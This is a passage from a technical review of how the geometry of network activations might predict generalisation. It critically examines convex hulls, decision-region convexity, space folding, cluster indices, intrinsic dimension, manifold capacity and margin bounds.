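The researchers then used the hulls as a classifier, giving each example the label of the class with the nearest hull. The table shows training accuracy first and test accuracy second, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Network itself | Hulls, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 94.8 | 98.8 / 98.3 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 98.6 / 97.9 | 98.4 / 97.6 |
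| CIFAR-10 | 94.7 / 46.6 | 56.4 / 52.2 | 58.3 / 51.9 | 61.1 / 50.8 | 62.3 / 49.4 |
| FOS-CS-5 | 79.7 / 59.4 | 73.8 / 67.8 | 73.1 / 67.5 | 73.0 / 67.2 | 73.0 / 66.6 |
| GOOGLE-8 | 99.2 / 95.1 | 96.3 / 93.9 | 96.9 / 94.8 | 97.7 / 95.4 | 97.9 / 95.5 |

Jia and colleagues claim that the nearest-hull method beats every network on test data at all four layers. In their own figures, it does so in 14 of 16 cases, by up to 8.4 points. The exceptions are the first two layers of GOOGLE-8, where the method scores below the network's 95.1%.

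For MNIST at least, the accuracy of the hull method may mostly reflect the shape of the data rather than what the networks do to it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) cites earlier work that assigned MNIST test digits to the nearest class hull in a space of 100 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise an image's patterns at different scales. Without a neural network, this method labelled more than 98.5% of the digits correctly, slightly more than the best layer in the table.

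### Does the hull classifier detect overfitting?

On CIFAR-10, the network's gap is 48.1 points, and the gap of the nearest-hull method at layer 4 is 12.9. On FOS-CS-5, the gaps are 20.3 and 6.4. Jia and colleagues conclude that nearest-hull accuracy can indicate overfitting and is a more reliable measure of a model's quality than the network's own accuracy.

Much of this contrast comes from how they calculate training accuracy. When they classify a training example, they leave it out of its own class's hull. If they left it in, its distance to that hull would be 0, and since no vector lies inside another class's hull, the hull method's training accuracy would be 100% in every layer. Its gap on CIFAR-10 at layer 4 would then be 50.6 points, larger than the network's. Leaving each example out is a sensible way to estimate accuracy on new data, but the resulting gap is not comparable with the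 network's, because the network's training accuracy is measured on the same examples it was trained on.

The leave-one-out accuracy may still be useful because it needs only training data. At layer 4, it is closer to the network's test accuracy than the training accuracy is on all four datasets. However, it is always too high, by 2.8 points on GOOGLE-8 and 15.7 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the gap that remains after leaving examples out also grows, from 4.2 points at layer 1 to 12.9 at layer 4. This may mean that later layers fit the particular training images more closely.

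With only one network per dataset, these results can't test whether hull measurements predict generalisation. The two datasets with the largest network gaps, CIFAR-10 and FOS-CS-5, also have the largest hull gaps, but this may be because they are harder tasks. A useful test would compare many networks trained on the same data, as in PGDL.

### New points are almost always outside

That every activation vector is extreme may have little to do with learning, because random points in high dimensions behave the same way. Suppose $N$ points lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin in $d$ dimensions, and we draw a new point $y$ uniformly from the ball. For each of the $N$ points $x_i$, imagine a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to $x_i$. If $y$ is outside all of these smaller balls, then the plane through $y$ at right angles to the line from the origin to $y$ has all $N$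 points strictly on one side, so $y$ can't be a weighted average of them. To be in the hull, $y$ must therefore be in one of the smaller balls. Each has a radius of at most one half and fills at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball, which gives

$$P(y \in \mathrm{hull}) \le \frac{N}{2^d}.$$

With 5,000 points in 64 dimensions, this probability is below one in a thousand trillion. If the $N$ points are themselves random, the probability that at least one of them lies in the hull of the others is at most $N^2/2^d$, which is practically zero for 5,000 points in 1,024 dimensions.

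Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make the general case in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They quote a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi that the probability of a new point from the ball falling inside the hull tends to 0 as $d$ grows if $N$ stays below $2^{d/2}/d$. They also state that the probability tends to 1 above this threshold, but the bound just given rules that out, since $N$ can be well above $2^{d/2}/d$ and still be a tiny fraction of $2^d$. The objection to hulls depends only on the first claim.

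Real images and activations are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They took the 512-dimensional activations of the image classifier ResNet-18, both with random weights and after training on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen coordinates.

| Images | Weights | Inside, 10 coordinates | 20 | 30 |
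|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR | trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |

For CIFAR and ImageNet, the share of test images outside the hull is almost the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate whether a network generalises. If nearly all test images are outside the hull for both good and bad networks, checking the hull won't distinguish them.

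The number of points needed for the convex hull to contain new points depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even if images occupy a curved surface with few dimensions of its own. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number needed still grew exponentially. They also warn against judging from two-dimensional plots of activations. When they plotted the corners of a high-dimensional cube, all of which are extreme points, common plotting methods placed many corners in the middle of the others.

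*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted, citing a 2009 textbook, that generalising in high dimensions requires making predictions outside the convex hull of the training data.

Earlier in 2021 than Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh also found that all test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie outside the training hull, but he focused on how far outside they are. In CIFAR-10's pixel space, the two most distant points of the hull are 13,621 apart and two training images are 4,838 apart on average, while the farthest test image is only about 3,500 from the hull. Random points would be much farther away, so he calls classifying test images moderate extrapolation. The distances are not negligible, however, because moving an image to the nearest point of the hull visibly changes the object in it.

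He found the same in the activation space of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where all test images were outside the hull even in the final layer, which has 64 dimensions. A follow-up, *Over-parameterization* (2022), cites this result in response to Balestriero and colleagues, whose title claim concerns more than 100 dimensions. It calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

Both sides agree that test images lie outside the hull, but they disagree about whether hulls are still worth studying. Distance to the hull is a better candidate than membership for predicting generalisation, because it can vary even when every test image lies outside. Distances in pixel space are the same for all networks trained on the same images, so they cannot help to compare those networks. Distances in a hidden layer could differ between networks, but Yousefzadeh's evidence on these comes from a single ResNet.

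### Convex regions instead of hulls

A related approach is to test whether the region a network assigns to a class is convex. At a given layer, this region consists of all activation vectors that the remaining layers would label as that class. If it is convex, it contains the convex hull of the activations of any examples the network assigns to the class. The idea comes from cognitive science, where Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts form convex regions in the mind and that this makes them easier to learn from few examples.

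Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measure this with two scores:

- **Euclidean convexity:** Take two examples that the network assigns to the same class, place ten equally spaced points on the line between their activations, and feed these through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that get the same label.
- **Graph convexity:** Connect each example to its ten nearest neighbours and find the shortest path between two examples of the class through this graph. The score is the share of intermediate examples on the path that belong to the class.

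The Euclidean score resembles the test by Schiff and colleagues that blends activations. If the next layer compensates, the score avoids the rescaling problem, because a straight line remains straight when we stretch one axis. The graph score depends on distances, so it avoids the problem only if the whole layer grows or shrinks by the same factor.

In the last hidden layer, the Euclidean score is always 100% because the output layer compares linear functions of the activations. Each class region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. As with disjoint hulls, any information about generalisation has to come from earlier layers or from the graph score.

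Tětková and colleagues studied five pretrained models, one each for photographs, speech, text, body movement and images of blood cells. They measured how convex each class was in the pretrained model, then fine-tuned the model on labelled data and recorded its recall for each class, meaning the share of that class's examples it recognised. Both convexity scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels, and fine-tuning generally increased them. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to have higher recall afterwards.

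The correlations are 0.24 for Euclidean convexity and 0.22 for graph convexity, each with an uncertainty of 0.06. Convexity therefore accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall, although the researchers call the association strong. The correlations combine classes from all five models, despite the researchers' warning that scores from different kinds of data are not directly comparable. They also do not control for how well the pretrained model already recognised each class, and convexity may partly measure this. The analysis compares classes within a few models, which is a different task from predicting the generalisation gaps of many networks.

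The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, a news article from the Technical University of Denmark, Jensen (2025) summarises it as showing that a model learns a task better the more convex its regions are. The correlations in the preprint support only a weak tendency of this kind.

Whether more convexity is desirable may also depend on the layer. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) compared convexity in vision models with how well the models match human behavioural data. In the 2024 preprint, they report a correlation of 0.91 in the first half of the models' layers, but −0.54 in the second half of fine-tuned models.

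### Counting folds

The space-folding measure follows a straight line between two inputs and records how the network's neurons switch on and off along the way. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, write a 1 for each hidden neuron with a positive output and a 0 for each of the others. This gives one pattern $\pi_i$ for each step along the line. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two patterns is the number of neurons in which they differ, and the folding score is

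$$\chi = 1 - \frac{\max_i d_H(\pi_1, \pi_i)}{\sum_i d_H(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})}.$$

The score is 0 if no neuron switches more than once. Suppose three neurons go from 000 to 111 and then to 001. They make five switches in total, but the pattern is never more than three switches from where it started, so $\chi = 1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. The same path in reverse scores 0.6, because the pattern is never more than two switches from its start. Rescaling neurons by positive factors does not affect the score, since it does not change which outputs are positive. Folding requires at least two hidden layers. In a network with one hidden layer, such as the mango network, each neuron switches at a flat boundary, which a straight line can cross only once.

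Lewandowski and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 60 hidden neurons in six arrangements, from two layers of 30 to ten layers of 6. For the best of five random seeds, the correlation between folding and depth was 0.987. Networks that did not reach satisfactory validation accuracy folded much less. The researchers hypothesise that the maximum folding score is associated with the ability to generalise.

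The evidence for this is thin. The correlation is with depth, not the generalisation gap, it comes from six networks, and only two of the five seeds trained well. Even for those seeds, validation accuracy was above 95% only up to five layers and fell to about 85% with ten. The most folded network was therefore also the least accurate of the six. The low folding of the unsuccessful networks doesn't settle the matter either, because their low validation accuracy may reflect a failure to learn the training data rather than a large generalisation gap.

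*The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025) repeats the hypothesis and outlines a training method that rewards folding. It also suggests that, for networks that generalise well, average folding may be a constant that depends on the architecture. If so, average folding could not rank such networks when they differ only in learning rate or batch size. A more direct test would keep the architecture fixed and train on increasing shares of random labels. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* lists this experiment as future work.

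## Cluster separation, dimension and capacity of class point clouds

A convex hull depends only on its outermost points, and in a wide layer nearly every point is outermost. Other summaries use all the points of a class, or average over many views of them. The Davies-Bouldin index compares the spread of each class with its distance from the other classes. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the points lie, and manifold capacity measures how easily planes can separate the classes.

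### The Davies-Bouldin index

Davies and Bouldin proposed their index in 1979 to judge how well data had been divided into clusters. For each cluster $i$, let $c_i$ be its centre (the average of its points) and $s_i$ the average distance from its points to the centre. For $k$ clusters, the standard form, which *Unsupervised Learning for Topological Classification of Transportation Networks* (2023) uses to group road networks, is

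$$\mathrm{DB} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \ne i} \frac{s_i + s_j}{\|c_i - c_j\|}.$$

The fraction is large when two clusters are wide compared with the distance between their centres. Each cluster contributes its largest fraction. Lower values mean better separation, and the minimum is 0.

In the hull example, class A has points at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and class B has points at (3, 1) and (5, 1). The class centres are (0, 1) and (4, 1), which are 4 apart, and each point is 1 from the centre of its class. The index is therefore (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

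If we multiply all coordinates by 10, the index remains 0.5 because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, but stretching a single axis changes it. If we multiply only the vertical axis by 10, class A has a spread of 10 and the index rises to 11/4 = 2.75. If we stretch only the horizontal axis by the same factor, the index falls to 11/40, or about 0.28. Rescaling a whole layer therefore leaves the index unchanged, but rescaling single neurons can change it.

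### How Interpex won PGDL

In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe how they won PGDL as team Interpex. They reasoned that if a network places all examples of a class close together in one layer, it will probably treat them alike in later layers and has probably learned what they have in common. A low Davies-Bouldin index should therefore accompany a small generalisation gap.

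The index's score depended heavily on the layer. When Natekar and Sharma computed it on the third layer from the end, its CMI was 25.22 on Task 1 and 22.19 on Task 2. They chose the first layer for a version meant to work on unknown architectures, and the scores fell to 1.76 and 7.98. They say early layers mostly detect edges and simple shapes, which makes the first layer an odd place to look for consistent representations of a class. They also warn that the last hidden layer may have tight clusters whatever the generalisation gap.

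The other factor in their winning entry was an error rate on mixed images. They averaged pairs of training images from the same class and counted how often the network failed to recognise the class. The restriction to one class matters because a network that never trained on mixtures will probably do badly on mixtures of different classes, however well it generalises. The test may also expose memorised labels. If one of two "truck" images is a mislabelled frog, a network that memorised it is likely to misclassify the average.

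BrAIn, the team that came third out of 24, measured separation with graphs. Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, took about 500 examples at a time and connected each one to the examples with the most similar activations in a given layer. They then added up the weights of the connections between different classes:

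$$\sigma = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \sum_{c} (Y_{ic} - Y_{jc})^2$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between examples $i$ and $j$ (0 if there is none), and $Y_{ic}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. They call $\sigma$ label variation, and a low value means that neighbours usually share a label. In the two-class example above, each point's nearest neighbour is in its own class, so $\sigma$ is 0 if we connect only nearest neighbours. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of 10 gives both class A points a neighbour in class B, so this measure also depends on how individual neurons are scaled.

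The table shows the CMI scores of both teams, including scores for three versions of BrAIn's measure. The first takes the largest label variation in the last three layers. The other two use the second-to-last layer and mixed training images, with either 80 graphs or one graph.

| Task | Interpex: index × error on mixed images | BrAIn: largest of three layers | BrAIn: mixed images, 80 graphs | BrAIn: mixed images, 1 graph |
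|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 27.74 | 5.61 | 6.07 |
| 2 | 32.05 | 37.44 | 16.82 | 6.44 |
| 4 | 31.79 | 0.21 | 15.42 | – |
| 5 | 15.92 | 0.55 | 10.66 | – |
| 6 | 43.99 | – | – | 13.90 |
| 7 | 12.59 | – | – | 7.56 |
| 8 | 9.24 | – | – | 16.23 |
| 9 | 25.86 | – | – | 2.28 |

BrAIn's first version beat Interpex on both public tasks but scored almost nothing on Tasks 4 and 5. Lassance and colleagues had tried many settings on the public tasks, so they had probably found ones that suited only those 150 networks. They submitted the one-graph version because they worried about the time limit, and it averaged 9.99 on the final tasks, against 22.92 for Interpex.

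The winning measure's average rose from 19.94 on the development tasks to 22.92 on the final tasks, although Mouton reports that the winning solution's performance dropped by 41%. The 41% probably comes from comparing 22.92 with 38.9, the team's best average on Tasks 4 and 5, which was obtained with a different measure based on margins.

Interpex's win is good evidence for combining the index with the error rate, but weak evidence for cluster separation, because it is hard to say how much the shape of the activations contributed. On Task 2, the product scored 32.05, compared with 22.75 for the error rate alone and 7.98 for the index alone, so including the index raised the score. On Task 1, the error rate and the product both scored 0. Natekar and Sharma had limited access to the final tasks and give only the product's scores for them.

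### When tight clusters mean little

Cluster measures become uninformative if training tightens the clusters of every network. When training continues long after the network classifies every training example correctly, the activations of each class in the last hidden layer shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. If every training point in the two-class example moves 99% of the way to its class centre, the index falls from 0.5 to 0.005. But test accuracy does not change if the activations of new examples stay where they were. The index may then mostly measure how long the network was trained.

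*Neuron with Steady Response Leads to Better Generalization* (2021) overlooks this problem. It proposes an extra term for the training loss and proves that, for a sufficiently large network, the term leads to solutions where a Davies-Bouldin measure is 0, which it equates with the best generalisation. But a sufficiently large network could also map all the images with the same random label to a single point, which would give it an index of 0 and test accuracy no better than chance. Networks with a lower index tended to generalise better in PGDL, but this does not mean that forcing the index to 0 will improve generalisation. Lassance and colleagues concede that badly overfitted networks can have low label variation too, which is why they added mixed images.

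The index can also be high when the classes are easy to separate. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (0, 20), and the other has points at (1, 0) and (1, 20). A linear boundary separates them perfectly, but the index is (10 + 10)/1 = 20, which is 40 times as high as in the first example.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without losing much information. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire runs through a space of 1,000 dimensions.

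The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, finds this number from distances alone. For each point $i$, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one and calls the result $\mu_i$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius. If the points are evenly spread at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The probability that it is more than $m$ times closer is therefore the volume of a ball $m$ times smaller, as a share of the whole:

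$$P(\mu_i > m) = m^{-d}$$

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In ten dimensions, this is true of only one point in 1,024. The value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios of $N$ points most likely is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i},$$

so if the logarithms average 0.1, the estimated dimension is 10. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant does not affect the ratios.

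In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets, all pretrained on ImageNet. They first measured single-class point clouds, using 500 images from each of seven categories. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell steadily towards the output. In an untrained VGG-16, it hardly changed from layer to layer.

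They then estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer's activations for about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers with 512 to 4,096 neurons. The correlation between these estimates and the top-5 test error, the share of test images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, was 0.94. Among the five ResNets alone, it was 0.99.

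The points appear to lie on curved surfaces. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, about 200 principal components were needed to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. The number of components also varied across layers in a similar way for trained and untrained networks, whereas the TwoNN estimates differed between them.

The correlation of 0.94 is high, but it comes from 14 networks that differ in many ways at once. Depth alone would also rank the five ResNets correctly, because deeper versions of this design are more accurate on ImageNet. The study did not compare networks of the same depth or use a score such as CMI. It also predicted test error, which is not interchangeable with the generalisation gap because ImageNet networks differ in training accuracy too. With 2,000 images from 1,000 categories, an image's two nearest neighbours will rarely both be from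 its own class, so the estimate reflects the arrangement of the classes more than the shape of any one of them.

An experiment with random labels is closer to a test of generalisation. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels until it made no training errors. The dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network, almost to the limit set by the ten output neurons, whereas with true labels it had fallen from layer to layer. They suggest that this growth could identify a network trained on inconsistent labels without a test set. The experiment used one small network and labels that made generalisation impossible, so it doesn't show whether dimension can distinguish a generalisation gap of 14 points from one of 20. When they trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the dimension of the last hidden layer dropped and then slowly rose again,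 even though there was little overfitting.

### Is the rise in dimension real?

The rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension, according to a result by Schulte and Rügamer cited in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026). They show that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, never increases dimension under two standard mathematical definitions. Ordinary convolutional and ReLU layers are Lipschitz maps. An estimate based on nearest neighbours can still increase, because a layer can change the ratios between distances.

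One of Ansuini and colleagues' own experiments fits this explanation. They brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels. An extra source of variation can't lower the true dimension, yet the estimate for the images fell from about 13 to about 3, because large differences in brightness had stretched the cloud along one direction. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, but its estimated dimension rose and then fell across the layers, while with the original images it had not risen. The early layers had presumably removed the differences in brightness. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the images, so a summary based on the early rise could be misleading when comparing networks trained on different data.

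Dimension estimates also depend on the estimator and the number of points. TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates in that range, including the peaks above 100, as lower bounds. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a TwoNN estimate that fell from 13.54 with 625 points to 10.21 with 5,000. Other estimators gave values from 5.5 to 43.8 for the same 5,000 points. The range across the 14 ImageNet networks was only about 13, so comparing networks requires the same estimator and the same number of images for each.

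### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity comes from statistical physics and neuroscience, where researchers call the cloud of one class an object manifold. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, represent each class by the convex hull of its activations. They project the hulls onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and ask whether a flat plane can still separate them. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half of the time. For $P$ classes, the capacity is

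$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_{\text{crit}}}.$$

Unlike the distance between hulls, which depends on the single best plane, capacity describes the average case over many random views of the layer, so two networks that both separate their training classes perfectly can still have different capacities. The theory breaks capacity down into three quantities:

$$\alpha = \Psi \cdot \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

The effective radius $R$ is the spread of a class relative to the position of its centre, and the effective dimension $D$ is the number of directions in which it spreads. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. If the classes were uncorrelated random spheres, $D$ would be the dimension of the spheres and $R$ their radius. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them.

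With $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 1$, the capacity is 0.2, and ten classes need 50 dimensions. If $R$ fell to 0.5 with $D$ and $\Psi$ unchanged, the capacity would be 0.5 and ten classes would need only 20 dimensions. Capacity does not grow without limit as the classes shrink to points, because $\Psi$ goes to 0.

Cohen and colleagues applied this theory to deep networks in 2020, and Natekar and Sharma cite their work as evidence that networks gradually untangle classes. Stephenson and colleagues used it in 2021 to study memorisation. As a predictor of the generalisation gap, capacity has the same weakness as the Davies-Bouldin index. Training rewards the separation of training classes, so a high capacity on training data may only mean that the network has fitted that data thoroughly. Stretching the axis of a single neuron can also change the capacity, because it changes which random projections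 keep the classes apart.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), an earlier paper by Chou, Le and colleagues, measured capacity on CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not been trained on. Capacity correlated strongly with accuracy on these classes across networks whose features had changed to different degrees during training. In the networks whose features had changed the most, accuracy was poor and the radius of the new classes was larger. Measuring capacity this way requires labelled examples of the new classes, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

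### Predicting failure on new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues therefore tried to predict performance on new classes from the original classes alone. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, VGG networks and a DenseNet, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three random seeds and two training algorithms. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99% and a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. The researchers then froze each network, trained a new linear output layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy on test images.

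CIFAR-10 accuracy was only weakly and inconsistently related to accuracy on the new classes. Effective dimension and utility predicted new-class accuracy much better across designs, whether computed on test or training images, with higher values associated with higher accuracy. The participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension that uses only the variances along a class's principal directions, also predicted it well, so the full theory may not be necessary.

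Ansuini and colleagues found the opposite, that a lower dimension went with better performance. The two studies define dimension differently and predict different outcomes. A network that discards everything irrelevant to ten classes may be very good at those ten but retain little information for telling apart a hundred others. Chou and colleagues suspect that strongly compressed networks rely on a few shortcuts, such as using background grass to recognise cows. The link between higher dimension and better generalisation holds only among networks that perform about equally well on the original task. Untrained networks, for example, have a very high dimension but generalise poorly.

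In a second test, Chou and colleagues used 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, which provides an older and a newer set of trained weights for each. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. If one set had clearly higher effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images, the researchers predicted that it would do better on nine other datasets, which include flowers, cars and skin lesions. This rule produced a prediction for 14 of the architectures listed in their results and was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). They report that choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

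That contrast is less impressive than it looks. For 13 of the 14 architectures, the rule favoured the older weights. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring any activations, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The rule's entire advantage over that strategy comes from one architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights on eight of the nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to a single family, RegNet, so the 126 comparisons are far from independent. For the three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the rule was right in only 12 of 27 cases. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied the training settings systematically.

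The benefit is also specific to frozen networks and new classes. When Chou and colleagues trained the whole network on the new data, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracy. When they kept the ten CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted the images with noise, fog or pixelation, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, and the link with effective dimension and utility did not hold.

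## Margin distributions across layers

The distance between two convex hulls limits the margin that any plane could achieve. A margin distribution consists of the margins that a trained network actually has, one for each training example. Mouton distinguishes margins measured at the input, in the hidden layers and at the output. Input and hidden margins are distances to the decision boundary, while an output margin is a difference between two scores.

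The idea that large margins go with good generalisation is older than deep learning. In every version, researchers have had to divide the margin by some measure of scale, and they disagree mainly about which measure to use.

### Margins before deep learning

The support vector machine, which Vapnik and his co-workers developed in the 1990s, separates two classes with the plane that has the largest margin. If the plane is $w \cdot x + b = 0$ and the label $y$ is +1 or −1, the margin of an example $x$ is $y(w \cdot x + b)/\|w\|$. Without the division by $\|w\|$, doubling $w$ and $b$ would double every margin but leave the plane where it was.

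*Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) extended the idea to classifiers that combine the votes of other classifiers. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method, trains simple classifiers one after another, each with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones misclassified, and gives each a weight in the vote. The weights add up to 1. An example's margin is the total weight of the votes for the correct label minus the total for the wrong label with the most weight. If the correct label gets 70% of the weight and that wrong label gets 20%, the margin is 0.5.

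Margins offered an explanation for why these votes can generalise better as they grow more complex, even when they already make no training errors. On a dataset of letters, AdaBoost made no training errors after combining five decision trees, and its test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, the test error had fallen to 3.1%. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 also fell, from about 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100.

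Schapire and colleagues proved a bound that fits this behaviour. With high probability, every weighted vote satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \Pr_{\text{train}}[\text{margin} < \theta] + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| \, \ln m}{\theta^2 m}}\right).$$

The first term on the right is the share of training examples with a margin below a threshold $\theta$, which can be any value between 0 and 1. $H$ is the set of simple classifiers available to the voting method, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $O$ omits a constant. The number of classifiers that vote does not appear in the bound, so adding more can't make it worse if the margins stay large.

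This is because a small committee can approximate a weighted vote with large margins. If we draw 50 voters at random with probability proportional to their weights, the committee has less than a 0.2% chance of misclassifying a two-class example with a margin of 0.5. There are far fewer possible committees of 50 than possible weighted votes of any size, which leaves less room for overfitting.

Schapire and colleagues warn that their bounds are too loose for quantitative predictions. With a million possible trees, 10,000 examples and $\theta = 0.5$, the last term of the bound is 0.23 before multiplying by the hidden constant, far above an error of 3.1%.

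Researchers then disagreed about which margins matter. Breiman proved a tighter bound than the one above, using only the smallest margin in the training set. But his algorithm arc-gv, which maximises that margin, did worse than AdaBoost in experiments, so he doubted the margin explanation of boosting. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) responds with an even tighter bound that uses the whole margin distribution. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* that bounds of this general form can hardly be improved. The smallest margin is a poor summary because one odd example can determine it, which was a good reason to study entire margin distributions in neural networks too. However, none of these papers settles how to reduce a distribution to a few numbers.

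### A bound from the output layer

Output margins also lead to a bound for neural networks. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of a given design satisfies

$$\text{error} \le \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|_2 \, R_A}{\gamma \, n} \ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

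$$\text{with} \quad R_A = \big(\rho_1 s_1 \cdot \rho_2 s_2 \cdots \rho_L s_L\big) \cdot \Big(\sum_i (t_i / s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\gamma$ is a margin threshold of one's choice, and $\hat R_\gamma$ is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less.
- $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths.
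- $W$ is the largest number of coordinates in any layer, including the input, and $L$ is the number of layers.
- $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.
- $\rho_i$ is the largest factor by which the layer's nonlinear function can stretch distances, which is 1 for the ReLU.
- $t_i$ measures how far the weight matrix is from a reference matrix fixed in advance. One subtracts the reference matrix, takes the length of each neuron's list of incoming weights, and adds up these lengths. The reference can be zero for a plain network, and the identity for a network whose layers add a correction to their input.
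- $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

$R_A$ is called the spectral complexity. Its first factor is an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The second corrects for aspects of the weight matrices' size that their largest stretch doesn't capture.

Dividing by $R_A$ is essential. If we multiply the output layer's weights by 1,000, all the output margins grow a thousandfold while the predictions stay the same. $R_A$ also grows a thousandfold, so the ratio $R_A/\gamma$ is unchanged. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that an unnormalised version of the bound can't be valid, because rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small.

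Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases, but after division by $R_A\|X\|_2/n$ the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Normalised margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and about as small for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 with random labels. The normalised distributions stabilised during training even though the weights kept growing.

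These comparisons involve large differences in difficulty between tasks. Among networks trained on the same task, the large study by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues found that a spectral measure tended to be higher when the generalisation gap was smaller, the reverse of what it should predict. One likely weakness is that the product of spectral norms multiplies the greatest possible stretch at every layer. If each of ten layers can at most double a vector's length, the product is 1,024, even if no image lies in the direction of greatest stretch at more than one or two layers.

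### Distances at any layer

In 2018, Jiang and colleagues gave up the theoretical guarantee and measured distances to the decision boundary at several layers. Any layer divides a network into a feature extractor, which produces the activations, and a classifier, which takes them as input. If margins matter for a classifier that works on raw inputs, they plausibly matter for one that works on activations too.

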